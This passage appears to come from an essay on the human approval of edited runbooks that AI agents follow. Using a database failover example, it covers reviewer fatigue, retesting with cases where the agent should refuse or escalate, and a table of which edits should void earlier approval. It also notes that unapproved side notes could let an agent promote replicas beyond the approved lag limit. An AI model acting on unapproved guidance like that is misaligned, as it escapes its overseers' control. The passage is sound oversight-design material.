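Human review is the most common safeguard, but its error rate is unknown. Reviewers may approve edits as carelessly as some engineers approve actions. The Amazon team had only a few edits a week to review, and D'Antonio and Xie warn that people may start to ignore the edits if there are many more. They suggest combining minor fixes into one weekly edit. That would save time, but a change that loosens a limit could easily go unnoticed among a dozen corrected links, so it should be reviewed separately.

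Retesting is a useful addition because it doesn't depend on a reviewer imagining every consequence. The tests should include cases where the agent should refuse or escalate, since an overly broad rule will pass any test where the right answer is to go ahead. They should also include incidents that played no part in writing the edit. Schabert and Peters reused only the same tasks when they retested after the escalation rule was reordered.

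### When an edit should void the approval

None of these systems has a complete rule for when an edited procedure needs fresh approval. ITIL's requirement to reassess a modified standard change comes close, but applying it to every spelling correction would discourage people from making corrections.

Choi and colleagues' definition of a gap suggests a more precise test. Instead of comparing the written policy with the intended one, the reviewer can compare the old runbook with the new one. If there is any situation in which the two versions permit different actions, the old approval shouldn't cover the new version. Here is how that would apply to the failover runbook:

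| Edit | Does the approval still hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a broken link to the replica's dashboard | Yes, if the new page shows the same measurement | The agent may do exactly what it could do before |
| Raise the limit from 10 seconds to 15 | No | The agent could lose more orders without asking |
| Define "unreachable" as no reply from three locations | No | The definition decides when the agent may isolate the primary |
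| Check the lag only after isolating the primary | No | The agent could stop the shop's orders and then be unable to continue |
| Lower the limit from 10 seconds to 5 | No, though the review can be brief | More failovers will need a person, so somebody has to be available |

The definition of "unreachable" is the easiest of these to mistake for a harmless clarification. Each agent used to have to choose its own test, but after the edit they will all isolate the primary under the same conditions. This may well be an improvement, though somebody with authority over the database should agree to those conditions.

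The approval also has to cover everything that determines how the agent interprets the runbook. PolicyBank's notes can change what an agent does without changing the policy's text, and so can the separate file that Nakayama and colleagues propose. If the organisation approves only the main document, an agent could start promoting replicas that are 15 seconds behind while the approved text still sets a limit of 10 seconds. The approval should name the version of the runbook and of any accompanying notes or files, and the agent should record those versions on each run.

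While an edit is waiting for approval, the agent can usually keep using the last approved version. But if the incident showed that the old version is dangerous, the organisation should suspend it, and the agent should send every case it covers to a person until a new version is ready. An organisation that relies on a record of successful runs, as the University of Texas at Austin does, should restart its count after an edit that changes what the agent may do.
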